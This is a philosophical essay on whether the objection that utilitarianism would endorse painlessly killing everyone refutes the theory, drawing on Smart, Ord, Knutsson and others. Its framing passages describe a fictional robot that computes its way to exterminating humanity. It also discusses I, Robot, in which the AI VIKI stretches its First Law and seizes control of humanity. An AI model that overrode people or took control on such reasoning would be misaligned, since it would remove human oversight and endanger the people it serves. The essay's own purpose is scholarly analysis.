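# Following moral theories to the letter: the literal-minded robot objection to consequentialism

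## The objection and the image of the literal-minded robot

Consequentialist moral theories hold that the rightness of acts depends, directly or through rules, only on how good the outcomes are. A familiar objection targets the view that morality comes down to minimising suffering. The critic says that killing everyone who can suffer would minimise suffering. The defender answers that only a robot in a bad science-fiction film would reason that way.

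The critic does not say whether killing everyone really would reduce suffering or would do so only in a contrived case, and the defender does not say what mistake the robot made. Without these details, it is hard to tell whether the defender has answered the objection or just made it sound silly.

### The terms of the dispute

An injunction is a moral theory's demand put as a short command, such as "minimise suffering" or "maximise happiness". It abbreviates the theory, which also has to specify whose suffering counts, over what period, and what to do when an act's outcome is uncertain. A critic who reasons only from the injunction may therefore not be addressing the full theory.

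Classical utilitarianism is the view that the right act produces the greatest sum of well-being, meaning happiness minus suffering. Vinding (2020), in *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, recalls holding this view and describes it as treating happiness and suffering as morally symmetric. Negative utilitarianism is the view that the right act produces the least suffering, with happiness given no weight of its own. The anonymous *Negative Utilitarianism FAQ* (2015), a long defence of the view, allows that happiness is still good in a weak sense, because a happy moment is a moment without suffering. Dreamless sleep and nonexistence are good in the same sense.

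The negative version of utilitarianism is the usual target because it counts only suffering. Let H be all the happiness that follows from an act and S all the suffering. A classical utilitarian looks for the largest H − S, and a negative utilitarian looks for the smallest S. Suppose that carrying on as we are leads to H = 100 and S = 10, and that killing everyone painlessly leads to zero for both. The classical utilitarian carries on, because 90 is greater than 0. The negative utilitarian chooses the killing, because it reduces suffering to zero, the lowest possible amount, and no amount of extra happiness in the first option would change that choice.

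The objection also applies to classical utilitarianism, since with H = 10 and S = 100 its sum also favours the empty world. The FAQ argues that for any view on which something is bad, one can imagine a future with so much of the bad thing in it that extinction would be better. The objection also arises in cases without a catastrophe. "Maximise happiness" appears to permit a doctor to kill one healthy but lonely and unhappy person and share out the organs among five others, who will between them enjoy and create more happiness than the one ever could. The philosopher Christopher Grau recalls this stock case in *There Is No “I” in “Robot”* (2011), an essay on the film *I, Robot*.

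What the injunction tells people to minimise also matters. The FAQ covers a second version of negative utilitarianism, which aims to reduce thwarted preferences. Most people strongly prefer to go on living, so on this version killing them is a serious evil in itself. The FAQ concedes that this does not fully solve the problem, because if the future would contain enough unsatisfied people, their thwarted preferences could in theory outweigh those thwarted by the killing.

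A criterion of rightness states what makes acts right, whether or not anyone should think about it when acting. A decision procedure is the method an agent uses to choose what to do. In chess, the right move in a winning position is one that keeps the win against best play, but no human player finds moves by checking every line to the end. Players develop their pieces, protect the king, and calculate when a mistake could be decisive. Ajantaival (2024), who defends theories that count only bad things such as suffering, argues similarly that working out the expected results of every action is slow and often impossible, so a consequentialist who tried it would do badly by consequentialist standards.

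### Three ways of taking an injunction literally

"Taking it literally" can mean following the words in a way that defeats their purpose. Vinding quotes an illustration from Daniel Breyer, a scholar of Buddhism, in which a cancer specialist works to rid her patients of the disease, and a patient's death does not count as a success. A doctor who was told to "get rid of the cancer on this ward" and gave the patients lethal injections would be following the instruction to the letter. Breyer concludes that a Buddhist cannot cure the world of suffering by annihilating the world.

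The comparison works because the specialist wants patients who are alive and well, and the words leave that out. It is much less clear whether a negative utilitarian wants anything that the words "minimise suffering" leave out. The FAQ answers "In theory: yes" to the question of whether the painless obliteration of the universe would be a good thing. It adds that abolishing suffering through science would be equally good by negative utilitarian standards and much better by everyone else's. On this view, an empty world would be one way of achieving the injunction's purpose.

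Another kind of literalism treats one instruction as the only one, and as having no limit. For example, parents ask a babysitter to keep the house quiet until the baby wakes, and the sitter takes the battery out of the smoke alarm. The sitter has understood the purpose of the request and served it, but the parents also want their child to be safe from fire, and did not think they had to say so.

When Karl Popper recommended something like "minimise suffering" in 1945, he meant it, according to the FAQ, only as a rule of thumb for policy-making. Ord (2013), in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, notes that Popper placed it alongside two other principles, tolerating the tolerant and resisting tyranny. R. N. Smart's 1958 argument that a negative utilitarian would have to support destroying the world applies to someone for whom minimising suffering is the whole of morality. Anyone who attributed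 that view to Popper would be making the babysitter's mistake. Strict negative utilitarians, however, do hold that view. They have considered tolerance and freedom and decided that these matter only so far as they reduce suffering. They may be wrong, but a reader who takes them to have a single ultimate principle has read them correctly.

Negative utilitarianism is a minority position. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of English-speaking philosophers, which Ajantaival cites, 21% of respondents favoured consequentialism alone, and negative utilitarianism is only one form of it.

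Finally, people call someone literal-minded for calculating directly from the injunction in every choice. A robot does this in the backstory of *I, Robot*, when it has to choose between saving the hero, Del Spooner, and saving a little girl. It estimates that Spooner has a 45% chance of survival and the girl 11%, and it saves Spooner, who dislikes robots ever after. Grau considers whether Spooner just thinks the robot miscalculated. The girl had more life ahead of her and probably more people who would miss her. A utilitarian could conclude that the robot should have tried to save her if her survival were worth a little over four times as much as his (0.45 divided by 0.11 is about 4.1). But Grau doubts that this is what bothers Spooner, and thinks he is offended that the robot calculated at all.

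These habits need not go together. The babysitter calculates nothing. A king who governs by custom and has never estimated a consequence might still believe that an empty world would be best. Someone else might calculate even trivial decisions, but include fairness, promises and friendship in the calculation and never come near a monstrous result.

So a remedy for one habit can fail to fix the others. Persuading the king to trust ordinary moral rules would not change his ranking of possible worlds, because he already trusts those rules. Reminding the doctor on the cancer ward what the hospital is for would help a great deal, but the same reminder would not help a reader who already understands the purpose and rejects every other principle.

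### What the robot adds

The film robot has all of these habits at once. Its only command is to minimise suffering, and it takes the wording literally and computes each act from it. The robot is also very powerful. An ordinary person who wanted to kill everyone would fail and cause a great deal of misery in the attempt. Critics avoid this problem by using a stipulated case, a thought experiment that fixes the facts in advance, for example that the killing is certain to succeed and painless. Film-makers avoid it by giving the computer control of an army.

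The robot of the films also does not hesitate, and treats the extermination of humanity like any other output. A woman who reasoned her way to the conclusion that she should kill everyone would, one hopes, start to suspect her reasoning. The FAQ recommends a strong presumption against irreversible decisions because a person may be mistaken about the facts and about what she ultimately values.

Screenwriters have a reason to pair consequentialism with robots. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld point out that applications of robotics typically rely on optimisation. The designers put all questions about value into a utility function u and all questions about knowledge into a probability function p. The system then picks the act with the highest expected value, the sum of p × u over the possible results. Such a system calculates from a single standard by design, whereas a human being has to make an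 effort to live that way.

It is unclear who first used the image of a robot in the defender's retort. Three of the fuller replies to the objection don't use it. The FAQ describes people who might "naively" attempt to destroy the world. Vinding separates what his views imply in theory from what his readers should do in practice. Ajantaival blames implausible interpretations of pure consequentialism. A similar put-down appears in a different argument. *The Problem with ‘Friendly’ Artificial Intelligence*, in The New Atlantis, quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on the idea that a machine bent on exterminating humanity would first make speeches to justify itself: "Only Evil Hollywood AIs do that". He was criticizing a screenwriter's cliché, not a way of reading a moral theory.

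Critics of utilitarianism also use the image of a machine. In AskPhilosophers' *Why is Utilitarianism rubbish?* a member of the public asks whether the theory requires us "to act as machines", without caring about what we feel. Critics use the robot to show what a person becomes by following the theory, while defenders use it to mock the critics' reading of the theory.

The robot that Grau discusses does not fit the defender's retort well. The robots of *I, Robot* obey three laws taken from Isaac Asimov's stories, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to allow one to come to harm. Read literally, this law protects each individual. The supercomputer VIKI takes it to cover humanity as a whole, concludes that humans are on the way to destroying themselves, and sends its robots to take control, sacrificing some people's freedom and safety. If VIKI misreads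 the law, it does so by reading it too loosely. Grau observes that the film gives the audience no reason to think VIKI's calculations are mistaken, and shows its robots killing nobody in the takeover. The audience is still supposed to root for Spooner.

If the audience is right, neither literal reading nor bad arithmetic explains the wrong. Grau suggests that people may reject the robot utilitarians because utilitarianism clashes with their convictions about justice, fairness and individual rights, which is also why they already reject it for human beings. That is awkward for the defender, who brought up the robot to argue that only the robot was at fault.

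It is also doubtful that only a robot would make the mistake. The FAQ asks whether, if negative utilitarianism became popular, anyone should worry about people naively trying to destroy the world. It holds that such an attempt would defeat its own aim, but still calls the possibility "indeed a reason for concern" and urges supporters to promote the view only together with the arguments against acting that way. If a theory's defenders think such a warning is needed, the literal reading must come fairly easily to people.

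### Misreading or implication

The dispute therefore turns on one question. Is the absurd act a misreading of the theory, or does it follow from the theory? The possible answers overlap, and it is common to hold more than one. Vinding, for instance, grants that ending sentient life at the push of a button could be right in a hypothetical case where the alternative is continued extreme suffering, and also holds that anyone who wants to minimise suffering has overriding reasons not to seek that end in practice. The main answers are these:

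- The act follows from the theory, and since no true moral theory could require it, the theory is false.
- The act follows only in stipulated cases, and in the world as it is the theory condemns any attempt at it.
- The theory supplies a criterion of rightness, and the robot goes wrong by using it as a decision procedure.
- The injunction is shorthand between people who share many other values, and it carries limits that nobody bothers to state.
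- The literal reading is a mistake about human ethics but a real hazard for anyone who gives a powerful machine a moral goal.
- A theory could be true of what people ought to do and still be the wrong thing to build into a machine.

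## The case that the objection refutes the theory

Critics of negative utilitarianism can make their case from its demand for the smallest sum of suffering, without reading the theory as a robot would. Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, takes this demand as the theory's criterion of rightness. Suppose that a woman can kill everyone painlessly, and that some suffering will remain if she does anything else. By the criterion, killing everyone is right and everything else is wrong, and she can reach this result without misunderstanding anything.

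Simon Knutsson finds it appealing to give happiness no moral weight, so he is not hostile to the theory. He reports that philosophers have discussed this argument against it more than any other.

### From Hedenius to Ord

The Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius made the argument in 1955 against a view of his own, so he was not caricaturing an opponent. He held that happiness and suffering both matter, but that some evils are so bad that no amount of good can make up for them. On this view, if the future contains even one of those evils, an empty world is better, however happy everyone else would have been. Knutsson (2016), in a reply to Ord, describes this as similar to negative utilitarianism, although Hedenius also valued things other than well-being. Gustaf Arrhenius and Krister Bykvist endorsed the argument in 1995, even though they counted themselves as "members of the negative utilitarian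 family". They thought that suffering weighs more than happiness and were looking for an acceptable version of that idea.

R. N. Smart (1958) put the argument into English in a two-page paper, *Negative Utilitarianism*. He imagined a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone now alive will suffer at least a little before dying a natural death, so using the weapon must reduce suffering, and a negative utilitarian ruler would have a duty to use it. The argument does not depend on a forecast about future generations, because preventing even a few toothaches next year would be enough to create the duty.

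He also argued, on the same principle, that a painless murder benefits the victim, who escapes all the illness he would otherwise have suffered. The family would grieve, and a society with no rule against murder might become chaotic, but the state could deal with that by issuing licences. Ord similarly argues in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* that, by the theory's standards, your mother's death is about as good as removing all her suffering and letting her live on in bliss. Even if her relatives' grief outweighed this, a negative utilitarian would have to believe that dying was excellent for her. These cases don't involve a doomsday device, so the objection is harder to dismiss as science fiction.

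J. J. C. Smart (1973), in *Utilitarianism for and against*, repeated his brother's argument and wrote that a negative utilitarian should approve of a "tyrannical but benevolent world exploder". He stopped short of calling the theory false. He doubted that it would appeal to many people once they saw what followed from it, but allowed that someone might like the principle enough to accept it anyway.

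Ord restated the argument in 2013 for acquaintances in the effective altruism movement who had adopted the theory, and dropped the condition that the world's end be painless. He wrote that a thoroughgoing negative utilitarian would support even a violent destruction of the world, because the suffering it caused would be small compared with the suffering of everyday life. If ending the world causes suffering s and letting it continue causes suffering S, then under the theory it is better to end the world whenever s is less than S. Ord doesn't estimate either quantity. The painless version is easier for a critic to defend because it sets s at zero.

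### The argument in steps

With the history stripped away, the argument runs like this:

1. According to negative utilitarianism, an act is right if and only if no available alternative would lead to less suffering.
2. There could be a situation in which someone is able to kill everyone painlessly and every alternative would leave some suffering.
3. So negative utilitarianism implies that in this situation killing everyone would be right and doing anything else would be wrong.
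4. Killing everyone in this situation would be wrong.
5. So negative utilitarianism is false.

The word "could" in step 2 matters because a criterion of rightness covers every possible act. A definition of "triangle" that included one square would be a bad definition, however rarely anyone drew that square. So practical obstacles to killing everyone, however large, do not refute the argument. As Knutsson points out, the criterion would still count the killing as right even if the ruler had trained herself to live by ordinary moral rules. According to Ord, even Popper supposed that Smart's conclusion would follow for anyone who used "minimise suffering" as a criterion of right action, which Popper did not.

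That leaves step 4, the claim that the killing would be wrong. R. N. Smart thought the ruler's action would obviously be wicked, and added that a utilitarian could explain why by pointing to the happiness in the lives destroyed. In a footnote he also suggested that conscious experience may be so remarkable that it is wrong to deprive the unborn of it, though he found the metaphysics of this odd. Neither explanation includes the reason most people would give first, that the ruler killed everyone without asking them.

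If killing everyone is wrong only because their happiness is lost, then a ruler who killed everyone and replaced them with happier people would have done nothing wrong.

### A worked example

Suppose the ruler can let the world continue, end it painlessly, or painlessly kill everyone and replace them with a larger population.

| Option | Happiness | Suffering | Happiness minus suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
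| The world continues | 1000 | 100 | 900 |
| The world ends | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| New people replace everyone | 3000 | 300 | 2700 |

A negative utilitarian goes by the suffering column, so she ends the world and ranks replacement last, because it triples the suffering. A classical utilitarian goes by the final column, so he ranks replacement first, continuation second and the empty world last. Despite their different rankings, both kill the entire existing population.

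Ord describes several views in between, but they do not necessarily do better. On one, happiness counts only to break ties between outcomes with equal suffering. No two outcomes in the table have equal suffering, so someone with this view also ends the world. On another, happiness can outweigh suffering only up to some threshold. If the threshold is below 100, the ruler ends the world. If it is between 100 and 300, she lets everyone live, since the replacement world contains too much suffering. If it is above 300, she may well choose replacement.

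Ord's weakest version counts both happiness and suffering but gives suffering extra weight. If that weight is w, each option scores its happiness minus w times its suffering, so continuation scores 1000 − 100w and replacement scores 3000 − 300w. Replacement scores highest when w is below 10. When w is above 10, both scores are negative and the empty world is best, with a score of zero. At exactly 10 all three options score zero, so no weight makes it uniquely best to leave people alone.

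This result depends on the replacement world having the same ratio of suffering to happiness as the present one. If the new population suffered 1500 units instead of 300, any weight between about 1.4 and 10 would favour letting the world continue. Ord also doubts that a weight like w means anything, because happiness and suffering have no natural common unit. Knutsson answers that this is as much a problem for classical utilitarians, who have to subtract suffering from happiness.

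### Knutsson's parity argument

In 1984 the philosopher Dale Jamieson wrote that many philosophers had rejected total utilitarianism partly because of the argument that a utilitarian cannot object to someone painlessly killing everyone now alive and replacing them with equally happy people. Knutsson observes that academic philosophers have barely mentioned this argument since, though they still cite the one against negative utilitarianism. He collects five "elimination arguments" from the literature. Two concern negative utilitarianism, and the other three concern classical utilitarianism, which he calls traditional.

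- *Elimination*: someone can painlessly kill all humans, or all sentient beings on Earth.
- *Paradise with Suffering*: the world has become a paradise, but some suffering, perhaps mild and brief, will occur if it goes on. Someone can kill everyone instantly and painlessly.
- *Traditional Utilitarian Elimination*: if life continues, the future will contain more suffering than happiness. Someone can end it painlessly.
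- *Suboptimal Earth*: someone can kill everyone and replace them with other beings, such as genetically modified animals or sentient machines, and the sum of well-being will be greater, possibly only slightly.
- *Suboptimal Paradise*: nobody suffers at all, but someone can kill everyone and replace them with beings who have slightly more well-being in total.

In each case, the theory implies that the killing would be right. J. J. C. Smart wrote in 1989 that a classical utilitarian could be a world exploder only if he were a pessimist like Schopenhauer, who thought that sentient beings were mostly more miserable than happy. Knutsson replies that a classical utilitarian need not be anywhere near that pessimistic, since the theory could require him to kill and replace everyone even if he thought their lives were wonderful.

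Knutsson goes further and argues that the classical theory has the more objectionable implications. A classical utilitarian might say that she would at least approve of killing everyone in fewer situations. Knutsson answers that "fewer" is unclear until someone explains how to count possible situations, and that in some situations, such as Replacement in the table, only the classical utilitarian would approve.

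He also argues that the loss in *Elimination* would be smaller than critics assume, because sentient beings on Earth fare terribly overall. As partial evidence, he lists ratings by the economist F. Bailey Norwood and the animal welfare expert Sara Shields, who scored the lives of American farm animals on a scale from −10 to 10. They gave caged laying hens −8 and −7 but disagreed widely about chickens raised for meat, giving them 3 and −8. Knutsson describes the ratings as judgement calls. Even if he is right about the animals, this does little to separate the theories, because a classical utilitarian who thought that life on Earth was this bad, and would stay so, would also want to end it.

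He thinks his strongest argument may be that killing people to make room for happier ones seems much harder to justify than killing to prevent something bad. People accept some killing of the second kind as the lesser evil, as when a vet puts down an injured animal or a police officer shoots someone who is about to murder a bystander. The argument has some force, but his examples differ greatly from *Elimination*. The injured animal benefits, and the would-be murderer has made himself a threat, whereas most of the people the ruler kills are neither in agony nor threatening anybody. The comparison is weaker still in *Paradise with Suffering*, where the evil prevented may be someone's mild headache.

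In *Suboptimal Paradise*, if nobody suffers whatever the ruler does, all her options have a total suffering of zero, so all of them are right by the negative utilitarian criterion. A negative utilitarian has no reason to kill the inhabitants, but cannot say that killing them would be wrong.

Finally, Knutsson defends giving happiness no weight. He holds that no experience is positive in itself, and says that even after major accomplishments he has mainly felt relief. When other people report positive experiences, he suspects the disagreement is about what to call them, and he is unsure what more anyone could say. A reader who thinks she has been happy will find little reason here to change her mind. So his case that the two theories are about equally vulnerable to the objection is stronger than his case that the classical theory is more vulnerable.

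Negative and classical utilitarianism may both be false, even if they are equally exposed to these arguments. Knutsson claims only that the arguments give no reason to prefer the classical theory. Someone who believes that killing innocent people is wrong in itself can use them against both theories. Utilitarian critics have more difficulty. Ord describes himself as very sympathetic to utilitarianism, and Knutsson asks why Ord's own theory can better answer the replacement argument.

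Some consequentialists have an answer. Ord notes that on certain views in population ethics, adding a happy person does not make the world better, although preserving an existing person's life is good. Someone who holds such a view sees no benefit in the replacement world's 3000 units of happiness and can let people live. But Ord mentions these views as a better fit for other people's intuitions and does not support them himself.

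### A case without killing

Johan Gustafsson grants that many counterexamples to negative utilitarianism have little force in a choice between it and classical utilitarianism, because similar ones work against the classical theory. In *Against negative utilitarianism*, he offers a new counterexample that he thinks avoids this problem (Gustafsson 2022).

In "Bliss versus Torture", the same people live for the same length of time in both outcomes. In outcome A, everyone enjoys a century of pure bliss followed by a pinprick. In outcome B, one person endures a century of torture and everyone else spends a century feeling neither pleasure nor pain. With enough people, the pinpricks add up to more suffering than the torture, so the negative utilitarian has to choose B. For instance, if a century of torture is as bad as a trillion pinpricks, any population above a trillion is large enough. Yet A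 seems better for everyone, and it is also more equal and contains no torture.

Letting happiness break ties does not help, because the two outcomes contain different amounts of suffering. That amendment does answer an earlier case of Ord's, in which a utopia without suffering is about to lose nearly all its joy, leaving its inhabitants with only muzak and potatoes. A strict negative utilitarian is indifferent to the loss, but one who uses happiness to break ties would save the utopia.

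The "Bliss versus Torture" case compares two outcomes. Nobody in it kills anyone or has to interpret an instruction, so a defender of consequentialism cannot blame a robot for the result.

Vinding (2022) answered a day later, in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"*. He mainly argues that the problem comes from adding up pinpricks until they outweigh torture, which classical utilitarians also do. Without the bliss, everyone in A has a neutral century followed by a minor pain, and the classical utilitarian chooses the torture too. Negative utilitarians can avoid this by holding that torture is worse than any number of pinpricks. Philosophers call such views lexical because they rank extreme suffering ahead of mild pain, as a dictionary puts every word starting with "a" ahead of every word starting with "b".

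Vinding then describes a case that he considers worse for the classical theory. In one outcome, everyone has a century of neutral experience. In the other, one person is tortured for a century, while everyone else has fifty years of torture, fifty years of equally intense pleasure, and one tiny extra pleasure at the end. For each of these others, the torture and the intense pleasure cancel out, leaving the tiny pleasure as a net gain. With enough people, these gains outweigh the one person's century of torture, so the classical utilitarian chooses the outcome in which everyone is tortured for at least fifty years.

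That is a horrible result, and most people would surely refuse the fifty years for themselves. Vinding cites a survey of 99 people in which roughly 45% would not accept one minute of intense suffering for any number of happy years. The survey is too small and informal to settle much, and about half the respondents did not refuse the trade. A classical utilitarian can also say that people who refuse fail to imagine a pleasure as intense as the torture. Gustafsson makes a similar reply about small pleasures in a footnote, and Vinding objects that it assumes pleasure can outweigh pain at all, which is the point in dispute.

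The same dispute affects Gustafsson's own case. A follower of Epicurus, who thinks the absence of pain is the highest good, would deny that bliss followed by a pinprick is better than a century of calm. But for anyone who thinks bliss is good for people, Gustafsson's case counts heavily against the version of negative utilitarianism that simply adds up pains.

Lexical versions avoid it but face another of his cases. Suppose that pain counts as severe above a certain intensity, and that there are two possible outcomes. In the first, everyone has a century of bliss, and then one person briefly feels the mildest severe pain. In the second, everyone has a century of pain just below the threshold. A lexical view implies that the second outcome is better. Vinding replies that a supporter can either accept a sharp threshold or deny that there is one. Knutsson illustrates the second reply with baldness,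 since some people are bald and others are not, but no single hair makes the difference.

Even if this works, lexical views still face the world destruction argument. If extreme suffering outranks everything else, a future that contains any of it is worse than an empty world, which is the problem Hedenius described in 1955.

### Accepting the conclusion

Some defenders accept this implication and keep the theory, as the *Negative Utilitarianism FAQ* does. David Pearce, in BLTC Research's *The Pinprick Argument* (2005), writes that a negative utilitarian is "logically compelled" to accept the destruction of the world if someone could do it painlessly. Because these defenders accept the derivation, they cannot also complain that the critic has misread them. They reject the intuition that the killing would be wrong, so they need a reason to distrust it.

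One possible reason is that people do not grasp the case. Nobody can picture eight billion deaths or all the suffering of the future, and people may not really believe the stipulation that the killing is painless and certain to succeed. In an appendix that he left out of the published paper, Knutsson (2017) suggests avoiding the large numbers by describing a case with fewer beings and ordinary levels of well-being. Imagine that the only sentient creatures anywhere are two hundred people on an island, who live about as well as most people do and want to go on living. Killing them in their sleep still seems wrong, and the size of the numbers can't explain why.

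Something morally irrelevant may trigger the intuition, but the trigger that Torbjörn Tännsjö proposes does not fit Smart's ruler. Tännsjö, a utilitarian, accepts that the doctor in the standard transplant case ought to kill if there are no bad side effects. According to Knutsson's appendix, he explains the contrary intuition as an evolved reluctance to kill at close quarters by physical force. This may explain the intuition about the doctor, but the ruler touches nobody, and people who feel no aversion to pressing a button still think that she should not press it.

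Pearce argues more broadly that natural selection has biased moral intuitions in favour of whatever spreads our genes, so an intuition can be strongly felt without being well grounded. A dread of extinction fits this account, because ancestors who didn't care whether their children survived left fewer descendants. People would therefore probably feel the dread whether or not extinction was bad.

But natural selection also gave people their aversion to pain and distress at the pain of others. If an evolutionary origin discredits an intuition, the negative utilitarian's starting point is also in doubt. She could answer that anyone in pain knows directly that it is bad and needs no intuition about imaginary cases. That may be right, but it supports only the claim that suffering is bad. Her theory also requires that nothing else matters, which she cannot learn from being in pain.

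People may also object to ending the world merely because it already exists. One way to test for this is to ask whether they would create, from nothing, a world with exactly the future that ours will have, torture included. Someone who would refuse to create that world but is horrified by ending it might be favouring the status quo. But ending a world kills its inhabitants, whereas declining to create one kills nobody, so only someone who already thinks that outcomes are all that matter will expect the two answers to agree.

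Pearce also appeals to experience. He argues that few of those who say no suffering could justify ending the world have felt the worst of it, and he believes that some suffering is atrocious enough to compel agreement with negative utilitarianism. He points to the approximately 800,000 people who kill themselves each year. Comfortable people probably do underestimate agony. But a person who finds her own life unbearable may still want her children to live, and agony may distort judgement as much as comfort does.

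A defender who rejects intuitions about extinction also has to be careful about which intuitions she keeps. Pearce supports his view with the intuition that no amount of happiness could outweigh the horrors of Auschwitz. Ord distrusts that intuition for the same reason that defenders distrust intuitions about extinction, which is that people cannot feel the difference between a million and a billion. The critic's intuition may still be unsound, but the reasons for discarding it either fail to apply to the ruler or also count against the intuitions that make negative utilitarianism attractive.

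### Changing the theory

A negative utilitarian who shares the critic's intuition can revise the theory instead. In *Exit Duty Generator*, Häyry (2023) openly adjusts his principles until they fit his own judgements about murder, extinction, abortion and other cases. On a version that counts only suffering, he says, someone who could make humankind vanish by pushing a "Big Red Button" would have a duty to push it. Häyry adds another fundamental need, to run one's own life, and holds that frustrating it is just as bad as frustrating the need to avoid suffering. On his revised theory, if humankind chooses to carry on despite the suffering involved, nobody has a duty to push the button.

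The added need alone can't produce this result. Häyry himself says that the longer people exist, the more pain and thwarted autonomy there will be, so someone who simply minimised the total of both would still have a reason to push the button. The theory's rules about when frustration creates duties are what stop her. Frustration that people accept creates no duties, and where relieving some people would frustrate others, the theory gives no final verdict and leaves the case to a fuller ethical analysis. Häyry acknowledges that this deferral goes against the idea of always minimising what is bad, so his version escapes the world destruction argument by giving up the criterion that the critics attacked.

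## The reply that the theory would not recommend the act in practice

A negative utilitarian can deny that she ought to do what the robot does without changing her theory. She can reply that the robot has the right goal but calculates badly. It counts the suffering that would end along with the world, but ignores the suffering that the attempt would cause, the chance of failure, and the good it could do with the same effort. Once all of this is counted, she can argue, the attempt is wrong under her theory.

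### Pearce on planning the end of the world

David Pearce concedes in his essay for BLTC Research that a painless end of the world would be right, but adds that nobody could plan and carry it out painlessly. Even thinking about the project, he says, would upset people. He concludes that the theory does not compel anyone to argue for ending the world, although a negative utilitarian may privately believe that it would have been better if the world had never existed.

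This argument is weak by itself. The distress has to be weighed against all the suffering that would otherwise occur, and Pearce thinks that amount is appalling. Ord's violent version of the case already allows for some suffering along the way. The distress would settle the matter only if it exceeded all the suffering that success would prevent.

If success were impossible, that would settle the matter, because there would be no possible benefit to weigh against the harm of trying. Pearce thinks that negative utilitarians cannot expect to persuade most people, and that if a policy is certain to fail and plotting it would only cause more suffering, a sophisticated negative utilitarian has a duty to argue against it. But the difficulty of persuading people only rules out an extinction that humanity chooses for itself, and R. N. Smart's ruler does not need to persuade anyone. Pearce is less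 definite about a lone agent with a doomsday device. He predicts that nobody will ever build one, but qualifies this with "probably".

### The chance of success

Suppose that success would remove 100 units of suffering, and failure would add 20 through fear, injury and reprisals. If the chance of success is p, the expected change in suffering is −100p + 20(1 − p), or 20 − 120p. The attempt therefore lowers expected suffering only if p is greater than one sixth. With a 10% chance of success, the attempt adds 8 units on average, and with a 50% chance it removes 40.

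More generally, if success removes B units of suffering and failure adds F, the theory recommends the attempt only if the chance of success exceeds F/(B + F). If B is a million and F is still 20, a chance of about one in 50,000 is enough. The future may contain a vast amount of suffering, so a defender can't rely only on the attempt being unlikely to work. She also needs to argue that success would achieve less than it seems to, or that failure would be much worse.

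### What success would leave behind

Knutsson collects several arguments that even a successful attempt would reduce suffering less than it might seem. If humans died but other animals did not, wild animals, many of which suffer badly, would have more room and no people left to help them. If every sentient being on Earth died, beings that suffer could evolve again. If humanity survived, it might also reduce suffering elsewhere in the universe, or settle places that a crueller civilisation would otherwise have taken.

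Ajantaival develops the last of these thoughts, arguing that a civilisation with the technology and motivation to end all suffering on Earth could probably also protect others beyond it. So the more capable humanity became of carrying out the robot's plan, the more good it might give up by doing so.

The table below shows how such facts change the sum. Each row alters one assumption in the original example.

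| Assumption | Suffering removed by success | Suffering added by failure | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 100 | 20 | Above 1/6 |
| Failure starts a long conflict | 100 | 500 | Above 5/6 |
| Humans would have prevented 60 units elsewhere | 40 | 20 | Above 1/3 |
| Humans would have prevented 150 units elsewhere | −50 | 20 | No chance is high enough |
| Humans would have caused 200 units elsewhere | 300 | 20 | Above 1/16 |

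In the fourth row, success makes things worse, so even a ruler who was sure of succeeding would have to leave the world alone. The defender would most like this row to be true, but the last row is also possible. Knutsson points out that human extinction would stop people from spreading suffering to other planets, and that a new civilisation might not have time to evolve before the Earth became uninhabitable. Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth.

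Knutsson argues that classical utilitarians face similar uncertainties about killing and replacing everyone, and that nobody has shown that negative utilitarianism is more likely than classical utilitarianism to require killing in practice. He does not claim that the calculation must come out against killing everyone.

### Working with people who disagree

According to the *Negative Utilitarianism FAQ*, an attempt to end the world would also be close to the worst thing a negative utilitarian could do by the standards of most other moral views. It would provoke strong hostility and destroy any chance of cooperation. War or the collapse of civilisation might only postpone the settlement of space, and the eventual settlers might care less about suffering.

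The FAQ compares three futures: one in which nobody from Earth settles space, a decent one in which people give some weight to suffering, and one that goes terribly wrong. It holds that the difference in suffering between the last two is much larger than between the first two. Suppose that a decent future contains 10 units of suffering and a terrible one 1,000. Replacing the decent future with an empty one prevents 10 units, while shifting two percentage points of probability from the terrible future to the decent one reduces expected suffering by nearly 20. Almost everybody would be glad to help with that shift.

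The comparison does not show that the decent future is better than the empty one by negative utilitarian standards, because an empty world would also avoid the terrible future's suffering. If the chance of the terrible future is 5%, expected suffering is 59.5 units, and someone who could reliably empty the world would reduce that to zero. The argument for cooperation depends on her being unable to do so and on her making enemies if she tries.

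Cooperation also raises the standard for the attempt. Under the theory, she should choose the option with the least suffering, so the attempt has to lead to less suffering than both the best peaceful alternative and doing nothing. If peaceful work in the original example would remove 40 units on average, the attempt needs a chance of success above one half instead of one sixth.

Knutsson describes a more speculative argument for respecting other people's values. In a very large universe, many agents like this one probably face similar choices. If she decides to override everyone else's values, her decision is some evidence that the others will override hers, and the total effect of their choices could be enormous. The argument depends on a disputed theory of rational choice, under which she should consider what her decision indicates about other agents even though she cannot influence them.

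The FAQ acknowledges that cooperation does not always give negative utilitarians a reason to want humanity to survive. It suggests that building shelters to let a few people survive a catastrophe and start again might be bad by negative utilitarian standards, because a rebuilt civilisation could have less humane values. It recommends telling the builders about this risk without opposing them in a hostile way, and perhaps agreeing with them that both sides will work on something else. This is very different from the robot's behaviour, but it will not much reassure someone who values human survival.

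### Absurd acts and the button

Critics also argue that negative utilitarians must approve of smaller-scale horrors, such as murdering people, or leaving them to die, to spare them future suffering. Ord claimed that by the theory's standards the best healthcare system is typically the one that saves the fewest lives. In *Varieties of minimalist moral views*, Ajantaival (2023) blames such conclusions on implausible readings of consequentialism and replies that consequentialists have to consider long-term and indirect effects, whatever they count as good or bad. General permission to murder would make society more dangerous and hostile, and Ajantaival regards hostility between future powers as a major cause of the worst possible futures. Protecting people's lives also helps them solve problems together.

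This is a good answer to the claim about healthcare, since a country that stopped treating its sick would be a frightening and miserable place. It is a less complete answer to the case of a single murder that nobody ever discovers. Ajantaival can say that a would-be murderer can rarely know that nobody will find out, and that people easily convince themselves that their own case is an exception. But these are reasons to distrust the would-be murderer's judgement, and they do not apply if that judgement happens to be right.

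Ajantaival also discusses an imagined button that would instantly end a whole world. He separates the question of whether pressing it would lead to the best outcome from the question of whether anyone should try to empty the real world. On the views he defends, pressing it would lead to the best outcome if the world would otherwise contain any suffering, even if it were a near-perfect paradise in which one person would have one brief, mild bad experience. To exclude other considerations, he imagines that everyone in this world lives in a separate simulation, as in the film *The Matrix*, so that no life affects any other. The person with the button lives outside the world, and the choice does not affect her.

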